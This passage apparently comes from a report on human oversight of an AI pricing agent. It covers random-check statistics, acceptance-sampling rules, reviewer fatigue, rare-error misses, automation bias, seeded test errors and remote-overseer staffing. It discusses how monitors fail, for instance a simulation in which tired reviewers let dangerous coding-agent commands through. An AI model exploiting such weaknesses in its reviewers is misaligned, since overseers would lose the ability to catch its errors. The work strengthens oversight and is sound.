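The retailer will probably never reach the last row. If 40 errors get through each day, 15,000 checks will contain three of them on average, and the chance of finding none is only 5%. Even with 3,000 checks, the chance of finding none is only 55%. If the checks do contain errors, the retailer can still calculate a limit by replacing the 3 with 4.7 for one error, 6.3 for two or 7.8 for three. One error in 3,000 checks therefore gives a limit of 0.16%, and three in 15,000 give a limit of 0.05%.

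These limits apply to the average rate over the whole period, and a long period may cover several versions of the agent. If the developer updates the agent every month, the retailer can make only about 6,000 checks on each version. Even if the retailer finds no errors in those checks, the agent could still be making up to 100 errors a day.

Random checks are much better at finding large, unexpected failures than at measuring low error rates. The 4,000 wrong pack sizes would make about 2% of unflagged changes wrong, and 200 checks would have a 98% chance of including at least one of these errors. A retailer with few reviewers can therefore expect to discover a failure this large within a day, but it will need months to measure a low error rate.

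### If reviewers miss errors

All of these calculations assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers to ask how thorough the search for side effects was before they draw conclusions from a count of zero. The same caution applies to prices. If reviewers recognise only some of the errors in front of them, the formula becomes:

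highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ (*n* × share of errors recognised)

If reviewers recognise half of the errors they see, 3,000 checks that find no errors show only that the error rate is below 0.2%. If they recognise only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that paid testers refused in Anthropic's experiment, the limit is 0.7%. The retailer can measure the share its reviewers recognise by seeding known errors among the items under review.

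An unflagged price change is also harder to judge than an alert, because the reviewer has no indication of what might be wrong with it. The reviewer may have to open the product page, check the supplier's invoice and look up the rival's price. Suppose a reviewer can make 100 quick checks a day and recognise 40% of the errors in them, or 50 thorough checks and recognise 90%. The thorough checks would catch more errors on average, since they are equivalent to 45 perfect checks a day and the quick ones to 40.

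### Checking some actions more often than others

A plain random sample contains mostly routine cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a sample of 100 items, of which 95 are routine, three are borderline and two are defective. Missing one of the two defects changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The alternative is to sample equal numbers from each group and reweight the results to match the groups' real sizes.

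The retailer has a similar problem with its best-sellers. They account for 5% of price changes but for most of the money lost to undetected errors:

| Group | Unflagged changes a day | Missed errors a day | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-sellers | 9,964 | 4 | £4,000 |
| Other products | 189,476 | 36 | £720 |

In a plain random sample of 200, only about ten checks would fall on best-sellers, and reviewers would find a best-seller error about once every 250 days. If the retailer gave each group 100 checks, reviewers would find one about every 25 days.

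The retailer then has to correct for having checked best-sellers more often. It can do this by estimating the errors in each group separately and adding them up:

estimated errors = Σ (changes in group × errors found in group ÷ checks in group)

Suppose that after 50 days, reviewers have made 5,000 checks in each group and found two errors among best-sellers and one among other products. The formula gives 4 errors a day for best-sellers and 38 for other products, or 42 in total, which is close to the true figure of 40. If the retailer instead applied the combined rate of three errors per 10,000 checks to all actions, it would estimate 60 a day.

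New and unusual cases also deserve extra checks because a clean overall record may be weak evidence about a small subgroup. The rule of three applies to subgroups too, so if 3,000 clean checks include only 30 on products launched this month, the error rate for new products could still be as high as 10%. The retailer could therefore set a minimum number of checks for new products, new suppliers and the first days of a sale. Suppressed alerts can be another group. Every group needs some checks, even if it looks routine, because weighting cannot correct for a group that reviewers never check.

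### Rules for tightening and relaxing review

The number of checks should also vary over time. The retailer needs more after a change of model or market, and can manage with fewer after a long clean record. If managers decide this case by case, they may cut checks whenever the team is busy, so it helps to write the rules down beforehand.

Manufacturers have such rules for acceptance sampling, in which a buyer inspects a random sample from each batch, or lot, and accepts the lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. The main international standard is ISO 2859-1, which *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) traces back to an American military standard. The International Organization for Standardization published a new edition in January 2026. According to ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the standard applies to records and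 administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods.

The buyer first chooses an acceptance quality limit, the highest average percentage of defective items that it considers acceptable. Tables then give the sample size and the number of defects allowed. Inspection starts at a normal level. Tightened inspection uses a stricter limit on defects, and reduced inspection uses a smaller sample. FAO's *Information Document on Practical Examples of Sampling Plans*, which applies the previous edition to food, and SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* set out when to switch:

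| Switch | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two lots out of five or fewer in a row fail |
| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | A score that measures recent results reaches 30 |
| Reduced to normal | One lot fails |
| Tightened to no sampling | Five lots fail during tightened inspection |

Instead of the score, FAO's simplified chart requires ten lots in a row without a rejection before a supplier gets lighter inspection, and the supplier loses it after one rejected lot. For suppliers that qualify, the new edition of ISO 2859-1 lets inspectors skip randomly chosen lots entirely.

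The retailer could treat each day's unflagged changes as a lot that fails if the 200 random checks find an error. At the usual rate of 40 missed errors a day, the chance that at least two days out of five fail is about 1.4%. If a bad update raised the number to 400, each day would have a 33% chance of failing, and the chance of at least two failures in five days would be 53%. Because a single error already fails a lot, the retailer could tighten the inspection only by adding checks. It could make 400 a day by reviewing 200 fewer of the lowest-ranked alerts.

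Relaxing the review needs more care, because at low error rates five clean days are common even if nobody has fixed the problem. The American military standard *MIL-STD-1916* allows inspection to return from tightened to normal only after a clean run and once the cause has been corrected. The retailer should require both too.

Acceptance sampling also suggests keeping a separate record of checks for each version of the agent that the developer releases. ISO intends its rules for a series of lots that one producer makes using one process, and requires inspectors to treat different processes separately. Even if the agent stays the same, its past results may no longer be a guide when the market changes. The retailer often knows about such changes in advance, so it can add checks before a big sale or a move into a new country instead of waiting for two bad days.

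### Checking a stream without batches

Some of the agent's actions arrive one at a time, and waiting for a batch would delay the response to an error. In 1943 the statistician Harold Dodge proposed a method for this, which Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes along with its many variants. Inspectors check every item until they have seen *i* good ones in a row. They then check only a fraction *f*, picked at random, and return to checking everything as soon as they find a defect. If a share *p* of items is defective, the average share they inspect is:

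*f* ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *p*)ⁱ)

This would suit the retailer's new types of promotion, which a manager has to approve at first. Suppose the manager reviews every promotion until 100 in a row are good, then one in 20. If 0.1% of promotions are bad, the manager reviews 5.5% of them in the long run. If 2% are bad, the share rises to 28%, and if 5% are bad, to 90%. The manager doesn't need to know the error rate beforehand, because the number of reviews adjusts to it.

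Hryniewicz considers returning to full inspection after a single defect the method's weakest point, because frequent switching is hard to organise. In a later version by Dodge and a colleague, inspectors return to full inspection only if they find another defect soon afterwards. That version tolerates isolated errors but gives less protection when quality suddenly gets worse. To address this, a further version has inspectors check the next four items after any defect.

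The formula assumes that errors are independent, but an agent's errors often aren't. One outdated feed can make 340 prices wrong at once, and an agent that misunderstands a supplier's terms may repeat the mistake in every promotion for that supplier. A manager who finds one bad promotion is therefore likely to find more errors by reviewing others with the same supplier, data feed or instruction than by reviewing whichever ones come next.

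### Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer

So far, more checks have always been better. But if reviewers tire, checking more actions could mean they catch fewer of the dangerous ones. Turan (2026) explores this possibility in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with a simulation of approval requests from a coding agent.

Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Many were deliberately difficult, such as installing a software package or running a deletion command disguised by encoding. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that scored at or above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without review.

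The reviewer is perfect up to a set capacity and then gets worse with each further action:

reliability = the larger of 0.2 and (1 − 0.02 × number of reviews beyond capacity)

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 actions catches every dangerous action among the first 25. The chance of catching a dangerous action falls to 80% by the 35th action and is 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan varied the threshold, which changed the share of actions sent to the reviewer, and measured how many dangerous actions got through. Some got through because they scored too low for review, and others because the tired reviewer missed them. For each capacity, the least harm occurred when the reviewer saw some of the actions but not all:

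| Reviewer's capacity | Share reviewed at the best setting | Dangerous actions let through at the best setting | Dangerous actions let through when everything is reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges choosing the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real reviewers, so the simulation only shows what would follow if people tired in this way. A different curve could change the best setting or remove the effect. The set of 125 actions is also small, and one person labelled it.

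Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict, and reports only moderate agreement among them about which actions are risky. They scored 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Because the reviewers were AI personas, the figure may be a poor guide to how often people would disagree.

The retailer shouldn't adopt the 64% to 72% range as a target, because only one in a thousand of its price changes is wrong. In Turan's set, 83 of the 125 actions (66%) were dangerous, so a good policy had to send most actions to the reviewer.

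The effect also depends on the order of the queue. In Turan's formula, reviewing more actions does harm because safe actions use up the reviewer's attention before dangerous ones arrive. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, any extra ones would come last and couldn't make the earlier reviews worse. An agent that needs approval before each step can't easily present its actions in that order, but the retailer can rank most of its pricing alerts. For the retailer, the simulation is therefore a stronger argument for ranking the queue than for shortening it. Studies of people are needed to find out how quickly real reviewers tire.

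### What review costs

Human review can cost more than the AI model's tokens. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) puts human oversight at 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of an agent that performs a customer service task at a bank, while tokens often account for 20% to 25%. For agents that help banks take on new customers, McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10% to 20% of cases. These figures come from McKinsey's work with clients, and the firm notes that tasks such as writing code have much higher token costs.

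That review rate makes sense for a bank that takes on a few thousand customers a year, because 2,500 new customers would mean only 250 to 500 reviews. The same rate at the retailer would mean 20,000 to 40,000 reviews a day, which would take a team of 200 to 400 people.

Suppose each reviewer does 22,000 reviews a year and costs the retailer £40,000, or about £1.80 per review. The 200 random checks then cost £360 a day. Plain random checks find one error every 25 days, so the retailer pays about £9,000 to find each error, while most of its errors cost £20.

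Random checks are therefore a very expensive way to correct individual prices. They pay for themselves when one error leads the retailer to a cause it can fix. The 40 missed errors together cost £4,720 a day. If finding one leads to a new rule that prevents half of this loss, the retailer recovers the £9,000 in about four days. The retailer should therefore expect reviewers to investigate each error they find in a random check, and give them time to do it.

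McKinsey recommends redesigning the work so that fewer cases need a person and each review is simpler. For the retailer, this could mean showing the supplier's invoice and the rival's product page beside each price. If that halved the time per check, the same £360 would pay for 400 checks a day, and the retailer would need half as long to show that an error rate is low.

### When a fixed percentage makes sense

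The strength of the evidence depends on the number of checks, not the percentage of actions checked. This is a problem for policies such as "review 5% of all actions", which many organisations would find simpler. At the retailer, 5% of price changes would be 10,000 reviews a day, which would take 100 people. If the agent also started 200 promotions a month, 5% would be only ten reviews. Even if all ten found no problems, more than a quarter of the promotions could still be bad.

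A fixed percentage is easier to defend when the volume of actions is steady and somebody has checked that it produces enough reviews. It can also be a reasonable starting point for a new agent, when the retailer has no record on which to base a better estimate.

A simple rule may also be worth using even if it isn't the most efficient one. Cook (2022), in *Military Standard 105*, argues that for manufacturers, the economic benefits of a standard outweigh the statistical benefits of a custom sampling plan. Outsiders can check whether a company followed a fixed rule, and a manager under pressure can't quietly replace it with a more convenient calculation. Cook also notes that the military standard allowed stricter or looser inspection, but only under explicit rules.

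An organisation may also want reviews that rarely find anything. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues that review should depend on risk. He accepts that a checkpoint may still be needed for audit or accountability even if people seldom intervene, but adds that a bank should be able to explain which risk it controls.

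For the retailer, a fixed minimum would work better than a fixed percentage. Its policy could require at least 200 random checks a day, with a minimum for best-sellers and new products, and state which events raise the number. Managers could add checks whenever they saw a reason, but would need approval from someone outside the pricing team to go below the minimum.

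## Keeping reviewers able to notice errors

A minimum of 200 random checks a day ensures that reviewers look at 200 unflagged price changes, but they may still miss an error. How often they miss one depends on how long they have been watching, how rare errors are and how much they trust the agent. Psychologists have studied the first two factors for decades, mostly with simulated radar screens and pictures.

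### Attention during a long watch

In 1943 the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the question in a laboratory. He built a clock whose single pointer moved one step every second and occasionally jumped two steps. Volunteers watched it for up to two hours and reported each double jump, which came about once every two minutes (Shalev, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*).

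Mackworth published the results in 1948. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Volunteers who took a half-hour break after the first half-hour recovered completely. A telephone message telling volunteers to try harder also produced a sharp improvement, which Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, attribute to the interruption rather than the encouragement. Warning volunteers in advance when to expect more signals had no effect.

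Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 such studies. For signals that didn't require the eye to follow a movement, the loss was small, and nearly all of it had occurred by about 35 minutes. He said none of the studies fully met his standards, partly because the volunteers had had so little practice.

The clock test is more like live monitoring than working through a queue. A double jump is over in a second, like a spike on a dashboard that scrolls out of view, whereas a price change in the queue stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. Klein and Feltmate report that the psychologist Donald Broadbent found no decline over time for signals that stay visible. Detection can also decline less on busier tasks. In some experiments with 6 to 36 sources to watch, it barely fell over several hours, although people missed many signals from the start. The retailer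 therefore needs to worry about long watches mainly for whoever is monitoring the dashboard.

Reviewers may catch fewer errors for two reasons. They may get worse at telling an error from a normal price, or they may start to demand stronger evidence before reporting one. A manager can ask overcautious reviewers to flag doubtful cases, but that won't help reviewers who no longer see the difference. Klein and Feltmate trace a long disagreement over which reason explains the decline. Literature reviews in the 1970s attributed it mostly to the stricter standard. A 1995 analysis of 42 studies also found a widespread loss of ability, but recent work has challenged that finding.

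### When errors are rare

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for a tool in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. They were also much quicker to decide that a picture contained no tool when tools were rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, researchers have since found the same effect in searches for driving hazards and in searches of baggage images and mammograms, among other tasks. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too. One exception is *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, which found no increase in misses, perhaps because the task was easy.

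People who rarely find anything seem to stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when threats are rare, searchers look at fewer objects in each bag and become less willing to report a threat. Searchers also miss some threats because they have got used to pressing the button for "nothing here". In one experiment, people who could correct their last answer caught such mistakes, so the retailer should give its reviewers an undo button.

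This task is closer to that of the retailer's reviewer. Both the searcher and the reviewer examine one item at a time, for as long as they choose, and give a verdict. But the size of the effect could be quite different for the reviewer, who compares a price with an invoice or a rival's web page, while the searcher looks for a familiar object.

At the retailer, the effect should be weak for alerts and strong for random checks. With the strict detector, 29% of alerts are real errors, so reviewers see them often. Among unflagged changes, about one in 5,000 is wrong. Each of the eight reviewers makes 25 random checks a day and so meets an error about once in 200 working days. Mitroff and Biggs studied rates nearly this low in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, using millions of searches from a phone game about airport security. Players were very bad at finding the rarest items, and detection fell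 by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in an item's frequency.

### Why a more reliable agent can be harder to oversee

Suppose reviewers examine every action of an agent that makes 1,000 errors a month. They catch 90% of errors while errors are common and 60% once errors become rare. The number that gets through is:

errors that get through = errors made × (1 − share caught)

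| Errors made | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| 500 | 60% | 300 | 200 |
| 250 | 60% | 150 | 100 |
| 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |

If the developer halves the agent's errors but the reviewers' attention drops to the lower level, twice as many errors reach customers as before. At that level of attention, the agent must make a quarter as many errors as it originally did just to keep the number reaching customers unchanged. If it makes a tenth as many, the number reaching customers falls by a factor of 2.5.

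The table exaggerates the danger by making detection drop all at once. If detection instead falls gradually from 90% at 1,000 errors to 60% at 100, along the kind of curve that Mitroff and Biggs found, then halving the errors from 1,000 leaves detection at about 81%. About 95 errors get through instead of 100, so customers see almost none of the improvement. Large improvements still reduce the number of errors that get through. In 10,000 of Wolfe's pictures, volunteers would miss 350 of 5,000 tools at the high rate and 30 of 100 at the low one.

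A retailer that buys a better agent should therefore not assume that its reviewers will keep catching the same share of errors. It would be especially unwise to loosen the hard limits at the same time on the grounds that people are still checking.

### Trust and loss of skill

Reviewers also come to trust the agent after a long run of correct prices. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output or actions without enough checking. Anchoring, a related bias, makes people more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own view. If the screen shows the agent's price of £46 for the kettle beside a fluent explanation, the reviewer may start by looking for reasons why that price is right.

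Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a chatbot's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. In the study closest to the retailer's situation, experienced programmers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. A reviewer who approves a price because it is inside every limit is taking the same kind of shortcut. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment let a clearly dangerous command through, but the result doesn't show whether they did so out of trust in the agent, haste or indifference.

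Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent makes people worse at overseeing it. They extend Bainbridge's point that skill decays without use, adding that people who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill. At the retailer, a new recruit who has only ever approved the agent's prices may not know what a kettle should cost in January.

Their position paper reports no new experiment. It draws on studies of lost skill and weaker critical thinking among people who use AI, on programmers' own accounts of losing concentration, and on early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had less brain connectivity. Writing essays is very different from reviewing prices, and the programmers' accounts can't show how many errors they missed. The evidence makes the decline plausible but doesn't show how fast or how large it is.

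The paper also describes a "potential" feedback loop. Developers often train their systems on human feedback and count approvals as successes. If tired overseers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training on those approvals would produce more output of that kind, and the next overseer would check even less. At the retailer, this could happen only if someone used the reviewers' approvals to train or adjust the agent. The retailer could then choose to use only approvals that an independent check had confirmed.

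One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. The difference is real but doesn't prove that people won't adapt. The retailer can check whether its own reviewers are adapting by comparing how many known errors they catch this year and next.

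### Breaks, second opinions and practice

Breaks have the best evidence, at least for live monitoring. Besides Mackworth's half-hour rest, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. If reviewers take turns watching the retailer's dashboard over an eight-hour day, there are 16 half-hour watches, or two for each reviewer, who can work on the queue in between. The case for such short shifts is weaker for the queue, because the prices stay there while a reviewer's attention wanders.

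Several simple ways of making people search longer have failed to remove the rare-target effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list experiments that forced searchers to wait before answering, showed them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at, or split the display in half. A ten-second delay on the retailer's "approve" button would therefore probably annoy reviewers more than it helped them.

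Changing the question has had better results. When experimenters asked searchers to choose the item that looked *most* like the target, instead of asking whether a target was present, the effect disappeared. It returned in a later experiment that also asked whether the chosen item really was a target. The retailer could try asking a reviewer to pick the most suspicious of 20 price changes, then using the supplier's invoice to determine whether that change is wrong. This would work better for errors that somebody can confirm from a document than for questions of judgement.

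To counter anchoring, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before they see the agent's. For the kettle, the reviewer would first see its cost, stock, recent sales and rivals' prices, then enter a reasonable price range. If the reviewer enters £48 to £52 and the agent has chosen £46, the disagreement is on record before the agent's explanation can sway the reviewer. This takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. The retailer could reserve this step for random checks and for managers' approvals of protected products.

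A second reviewer can catch errors the first one missed, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people search made them less likely to miss rare targets, and another in which it didn't. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* says the searchers in the second study worked together on the same task. Working together may be part of the problem, since each can rely on the other. If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 16%. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone, so the true figure will be higher. The second reviewer should at least not see the first one's verdict.

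The retailer shouldn't review everything twice, even if the two reviewers miss errors independently. If each reviewer catches 60% of errors, 200 single checks catch as many errors as 120 perfect checks would, while 100 double checks, which take the same effort, catch only as many as 84 would. Random checks are meant to discover what is going wrong, so it is better for them to cover more price changes. A second review makes more sense for the 43 approvals a day on protected products, where the aim is to stop each individual error.

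To keep overseers from losing skill, Mitchell and colleagues propose that they regularly do the underlying work without AI. A reviewer at the retailer might price 30 products by hand each month and compare the results with the agent's. The reasoning is sound, but they don't test whether this practice helps people catch an agent's errors. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which several hundred rounds of practice made a detection task automatic, and performance then stayed steady throughout the watch. Such practice may help reviewers spot a misplaced decimal point, but it is less likely to help them notice a price that is wrong because a flood has contaminated the tap water.

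### Seeded errors and airport screening

Airports have long tested screeners with seeded errors, which are known errors hidden among the real items. Becker and colleagues explain that many countries require threat image projection, which inserts a fictitious image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a traveller's bag. When the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that the image was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

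Airports use the system mainly for training and monitoring performance, but seeding may also help people find real targets. Becker and colleagues tested this with 102 students who searched for a letter T among similar L-based shapes. In the ordinary condition, students saw 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, and got no feedback. In the other condition, the experimenters added 50 displays with feedback. Some students got these in a block in the middle, with a T in half of them, and others got them scattered throughout, with a T in all of them. Both versions improved detection of the T in the original displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. With the added displays, students also spent about 3.0 seconds on displays without a T, up from 2.8.

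Later experiments in the series suggest that the benefit comes from making targets seem more common, and that feedback isn't essential. But when students searched for both a T and an O, seeding one letter mainly helped them find that letter. If the retailer seeds only misplaced decimal points, its reviewers may get better at finding those but no better at finding wrong pack sizes. The retailer should seed every kind of error it knows about, and shouldn't expect much help with kinds nobody has thought of.

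The experiment is fairly similar in structure to the retailer's random checks, since people judge a series of items that are nearly all fine. The content is less similar, and students searching for letters have little at stake. In an older experiment, bursts of common targets increased both detection and false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people screen each image, so seeding may not add much where there is already a second review.

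Keeping reviewers alert may take many more seeded errors than measuring their performance does. The scattered seeds in Becker's experiment raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in its random checks, the retailer would have to add about 67 seeded errors to the daily 200, at a cost of £120 a day. Adding ten a day would cost £18 and raise the share to about 5%. The retailer would have to test whether that is enough to keep reviewers searching properly.

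### How many seeded errors to use

If reviewers catch a share *d* of *n* seeded errors, the 95% margin of error on that share is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(*d* × (1 − *d*) ÷ *n*)

For reviewers who catch 80%, and ten seeds a day divided equally among eight people, this gives:

| Seeded errors | Margin | Time to test the team | Time to test one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±18 points | 2 days | 16 days |
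| 50 | ±11 points | 5 days | 40 days |
| 100 | ±8 points | 10 days | 80 days |
| 400 | ±4 points | 40 days | 320 days |

Fifty seeds are enough to tell a team that catches 90% from one that catches 60%, so the retailer could detect the drop in the earlier example within a week. Getting a useful figure for an individual reviewer takes months. The retailer would also need five times as many seeds to get separate figures for five kinds of error.

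The retailer can also use the result to estimate how many real errors remain. If reviewers catch 80% of seeds and find eight real errors in their random checks, the checks probably contained about ten. This works only if the seeds are as hard to find as real errors. Seeds taken from past errors will tend to make the estimate of *d* too high, because those are errors somebody managed to find. The retailer can make the estimate more realistic by including errors that reviewers missed and customers later reported.

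Reviewers may learn to recognise seeds from signs such as a product the shop doesn't stock, a rival's price in an unusual format, or an error that is always larger than the real ones. They then score well on the test while missing real errors. To prevent this, software can copy a genuine record and change one fact, and the retailer can retire each seed after one use. If reviewers catch 95% of seeds but complaints keep revealing errors they passed, the seeds have probably become too easy to spot.

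A worse outcome is that a seeded price reaches a customer. The risk is small when review happens after the fact, because the seed can exist only as a false record in the reviewer's queue while the shop keeps the real price. Prior approval is more dangerous, since a manager who misses a seeded price of £4.99 will click "approve". The seeding software should change only what the reviewer sees and have no permission to publish prices. The publishing system should reject any item with a seed's identifier, and a daily count should confirm that every seed added to the queue was removed. Seeds also have to stay out of the sales records and the data the agent learns from.

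### Why approval share and speed mislead

The share of actions a reviewer approves is easy to measure, but it is a poor measure of how well they catch errors. If one of 1,000 price changes is wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 999 and someone who clicks without reading approves all 1,000, so their approval shares differ by a tenth of a percentage point.

The share of alerts a reviewer dismisses also doesn't show how well they notice errors. Of the prices the strict detector flags, 29% are wrong, so a perfect reviewer would reject those and let the other 71% stand. Someone who rejected 29% of the flagged prices at random would also let 71% stand, but would catch fewer than a third of the errors.

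Speed is also ambiguous, because a quick reviewer may be skimming, or may be alert and know the products well. In Wolfe's experiment, faster answers went with more misses. But Klein and Feltmate describe a vigilance experiment in which people reported the most signals, and the fewest false ones, when they were reacting fastest to a light. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets for reviews per hour because they make skimming more likely.

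The retailer should instead measure the share of seeded errors that a reviewer catches and the share of correct prices that the reviewer wrongly rejects. For the second, it can use price changes that two people have independently confirmed as correct. Both figures matter, as two imaginary reviewers show:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught | 90% | 70% |
| Correct prices rejected | 30% | 5% |
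| Real errors found in 560 alerts | 144 | 112 |
| Correct prices rejected in 560 alerts | 120 | 20 |

A finds 32 more errors but also reverses 100 more good prices. A's approach is better for the retailer if an average missed error costs more than about three times as much as a wrongly reversed price. A manager who looked only at the first line would prefer A whatever the two costs were.

Tracking both figures over time helps explain a decline. If a reviewer catches fewer errors and rejects fewer correct prices, they have probably become more reluctant to object. If they catch fewer errors but reject as many correct prices as before, they are finding it harder to tell wrong prices from correct ones. Inattention can produce either pattern, so a decline is a reason to talk to the reviewer before deciding what is wrong.

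Review speed and approval share can still serve as early warnings if the retailer compares each reviewer with their own past record. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, and for reviews that take no longer when the agent's actions become more complex. They also propose their own measure, which is whether reviewers ask for more evidence when more is at stake. The retailer could record whether a reviewer opens the supplier's invoice before approving a large change to a best-seller, though some reviewers will open it without reading it once they know this is recorded.

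Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that a company could use the data to judge staff. Judgments based on few seeds would also be unreliable. If all eight reviewers caught 80% of errors and the retailer tested each with 100 seeds, the best and worst scores would differ by about 11 points on average through chance alone. When a reviewer scores low, the retailer should first test them with more seeds, then give them a break, a different task or retraining if the score stays low.

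## Staffing and connecting a remote oversight team

Even a reviewer who catches every seeded error is of little use if the agent has to wait an hour for an answer. The wait depends on how many agents each person oversees and how often those agents need help. Roboticists have a formula for estimating how many agents one person can oversee, and experience with driverless taxis shows how such estimates can go wrong on real streets.

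### How many agents one person can oversee

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use the title's term for the number of robots that one person can operate at once. A common way to estimate it is:

fan-out = (time an agent runs unattended + time an intervention takes) ÷ time an intervention takes

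Suppose the retailer runs a separate copy of its pricing agent for each product category. If each copy runs for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of a person's time, the fan-out is (20 + 2) ÷ 2, or 11. The overseer helps each copy in turn and gets back to the first one just as its 20 minutes run out.

This works only if the copies take turns asking for help. In practice, three may ask in the same minute and then none for a quarter of an hour, and the overseer can't save the idle time for later. The unattended time is also easy to overestimate, because it should end when the agent's work falls below an acceptable standard, and the agent may not ask for help at that point. A pricing agent that relies on a broken data feed, for example, will carry on without asking anyone.

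Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting time to the estimate for simulated drones. The predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%, mainly because of delays when operators lost track of the situation. Even in a highly automated system where operators dealt only with exceptions, it fell by 36%. Similar reductions would bring the retailer's 11 copies down to about four (at 67%) or seven (at 36%). Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, propose a model that they report is more accurate than the usual models based on neglect time.

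### Why waits grow so quickly

The load is the share of an overseer's time that requests take up. If requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the average wait before a single overseer starts on a request is:

average wait = average handling time × load ÷ (1 − load)

If each copy of the pricing agent goes on pricing other products while it waits, it makes a 2-minute request every 20 minutes and adds 10% to the load:

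| Copies per overseer | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 7 | 70% | 4.7 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 10 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The ninth copy adds more to the wait than the previous three together. If every request took exactly 2 minutes, the waits would be half as long but would grow in the same way. Agents that stop all work while they wait can't make new requests, which keeps the queue shorter. With 11 such agents, the average wait would be about 4 minutes.

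Sharing one queue shortens waits much more than a small change in the number of agents does. If eight overseers each look after their own nine copies, requests wait 18 minutes on average. If the same eight people share one queue for all 72 copies, the average falls to about 1.8 minutes, because nobody sits idle while a colleague has a backlog. This assumes that anyone can answer any request, so the retailer would lose some of the benefit if only one overseer could answer requests about wine.

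### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published more about its remote staff than most companies. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one assistant for every 43 vehicles. In September, Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reported a fleet of over 3,800 but still cited the February staffing figure, so the current ratio is uncertain.

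The ratio counts parked cars as well as moving ones. Waymo's cars drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week in February, so each hour of an assistant's time covered about 340 miles and 34 rides. If an answer takes 30 seconds and assistants are busy half the time, they could give almost two answers per ride. They may give far fewer, so the staffing figures alone can't show how much the cars depend on them.

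Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies with self-driving vehicles how often their remote staff intervene, and none disclosed it (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Typical one-way delays between vehicle and remote staff ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds among the companies that reported them, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Tesla and Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, gave no delay figures. Aurora answered instead that a truck should remain safe even if nobody responds to it (Interiano, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, 2026).

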